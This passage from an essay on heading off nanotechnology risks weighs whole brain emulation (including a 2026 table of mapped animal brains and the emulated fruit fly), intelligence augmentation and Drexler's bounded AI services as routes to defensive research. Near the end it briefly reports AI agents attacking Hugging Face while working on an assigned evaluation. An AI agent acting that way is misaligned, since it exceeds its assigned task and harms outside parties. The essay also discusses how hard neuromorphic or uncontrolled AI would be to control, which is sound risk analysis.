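The table assumes that uploading succeeds, but brain research might instead lead to neuromorphic AI. If such an AI had a 50% chance of ending humanity, then in the middle row, about a one-in-four chance of producing it would cancel the advantage of developing nanotechnology first. A neuromorphic AI could still do defensive research before replicators arrive if people controlled it, but it would be harder to control than the alternatives.

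### Whether anyone could choose uploading

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that the first intelligence greater than ours would be an upload. A computer that simulates every important detail of a brain needs far more processing power than the brain itself. Researchers who could scan individual neurons in that detail would also have excellent pictures of neural circuits for years before anyone finished an upload. With that hardware and knowledge, somebody would probably build an AI first.

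An ordinary upload wouldn't be a superintelligence either. Somebody would have to improve it, and brains didn't evolve to be easy to modify. Even a small change in brain chemistry can cause serious mental illness. Yudkowsky compared the plan to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747. That might be possible, but anyone who knew enough to do it could build the aeroplane more easily.

His conclusion looks stronger now, although AI developers took a different route and built very capable systems without detailed brain scans. People who want uploads to come first can no longer assume that AI progress depends on discoveries about the brain.

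The same reasoning has led some people to oppose research on uploading. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project which solves between 5% and 95% of the problems would mostly help people build more capable AI, and that most successful projects would stop in that range. One reader replied that mapping whole brains is an exception because it may do more good than harm. The danger may be small in any case. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That figure is very rough, but it fits the small part that neuroscience now plays in AI.

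### Brains on computers in 2026

Researchers have complete maps only for very small nervous systems. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with later work.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | What they have simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Basic movement |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with tracing unfinished | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
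| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Parts of feeding, grooming and walking |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | A simplified network of the right size |

The 2024 human brain simulation was mainly a test of hardware. It ran on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120 of real time, so a minute of simulated brain activity took two hours. It didn't copy a particular person's brain, because nobody has a complete wiring map of one. Researchers have scanned a cubic millimetre of human cortex, but they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

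In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fruit fly brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains how the system works. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as contact with food into electrical inputs for the matching sensory neurons. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A few output neurons then control turning, forward speed and the mouthpart the fly uses to feed.

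The fly shows that a wiring map and fairly simple model neurons can produce recognisable behaviour, but it is still a long way from an upload. AI software had to infer whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, and the visual system relies on a separate model that is still under development. When The Decoder reported the announcement, Eon hadn't released the code that links the brain to the body, so outsiders couldn't check the new part. The brain model came from work that Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and his colleagues had published in 2024, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

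Researchers later released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says that nobody has uploaded a fly. He looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of these flies had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The one that played Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, had trained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

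Brain emulation is improving, but much more slowly than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the flow of data from the best brain recordings grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. At the rate Epoch AI measured in 2024, the computing power used to train leading AI models grows that much in about three years. These are different kinds of progress, but brain emulation is also a much smaller field. Fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly, and it probably spends tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI.

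Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost below $100 billion. It also identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main obstacle to better models, so cheap maps alone won't be enough.

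Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s at the earliest, and thinks the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes this estimate and adds that Schons seems to mean a generic brain that can't learn over long periods, rather than an upload of a particular person.

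A controlled AI as capable as people could speed up the development of uploading, but according to the essay it would still take at least six months after such an AI arrives, and probably more than a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. Running an upload would also cost about $40,000 an hour. At up to five times human speed, it would do an hour's worth of human work for at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a highly paid professional.

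So uploads probably can't supply defensive research before AI does. They might still supply it before replicators arrive if governments stopped AI development for several decades and nanotechnology advanced slowly. Uploads made with ordinary microscopes might then have many years to work on shields. Uploads that depend on molecular nanotechnology would arrive only after assemblers, when the vulnerability window might already be open, so they could help to close it but not to prepare for it.

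### Making people more intelligent

Bostrom's 2002 paper also lists intelligence augmentation among the technologies that could reduce many risks at once. He saw a strong initial case for developing it as vigorously as possible. Cleverer people could start work on shields, agreements between governments and controlling AI before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence.

Eth suggests that neural probes could also help, either by improving the brain directly or by connecting it more closely to computers. An AI might then work as an extension of a person. Existing implants let some paralysed people control a computer, but nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person a much better scientist.

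Yudkowsky considered working on enhancement early in his career but chose AI because he didn't expect enhancement to arrive in time. He feared that regulators would forbid the experiments and that large changes might drive people insane. He also thought a small improvement would achieve little, since recruiting an exceptionally clever person would be easier, and that a large one would be dangerous in the wrong person, who might build an uncontrolled AI.

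Genetic methods would take decades because the enhanced children would have to grow up. Someone born in 2030 would be unlikely to lead a research team before 2060. That is too late if AI brings nanotechnology in the 2030s, but early enough if advanced nanotechnology arrives around 2110, Snodin's median estimate. Enhanced researchers could therefore work on defences before replicators arrive, but mainly if both AI and nanotechnology develop slowly.

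### Specialised AI services

In his 2018 talk, Drexler suggested that people could have superintelligent help without building a single superintelligent agent. He imagined a growing collection of AI services that could eventually do any task, including developing new services. Each would do a limited job with limited time and resources. In one of his examples, a program that could translate any book extremely well would have to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, but it would still only translate.

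Some AI services would have to plan and act, as a self-driving car does. For important decisions, Drexler expected AI systems to offer several plans with different advantages and let people choose, because leaders wouldn't want to give up their power. Another system could predict how people would feel about each plan's results, which might stop a planner from doing something nearly everyone would hate.

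This route is the most likely to supply defensive research before replicators arrive. One service could search sensor data for unfamiliar machines, another could design proteins that stick to them, and a third could test shields in simulation. People could start this work long before anyone builds an assembler, though parts of a shield would have to wait until one exists.

Attackers could use many of the same services, and limiting each service to one task doesn't stop a person from combining several. Companies may also fail to keep the tasks limited. OpenAI's agents, for example, were working on an assigned evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. Customers often want agents to handle a whole project with little supervision, so the market may not produce the bounded services Drexler described. Governments that want defensive research could start with detection software, which needs a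 lot of sensor data but no power to order materials, run a laboratory or release anything outdoors.
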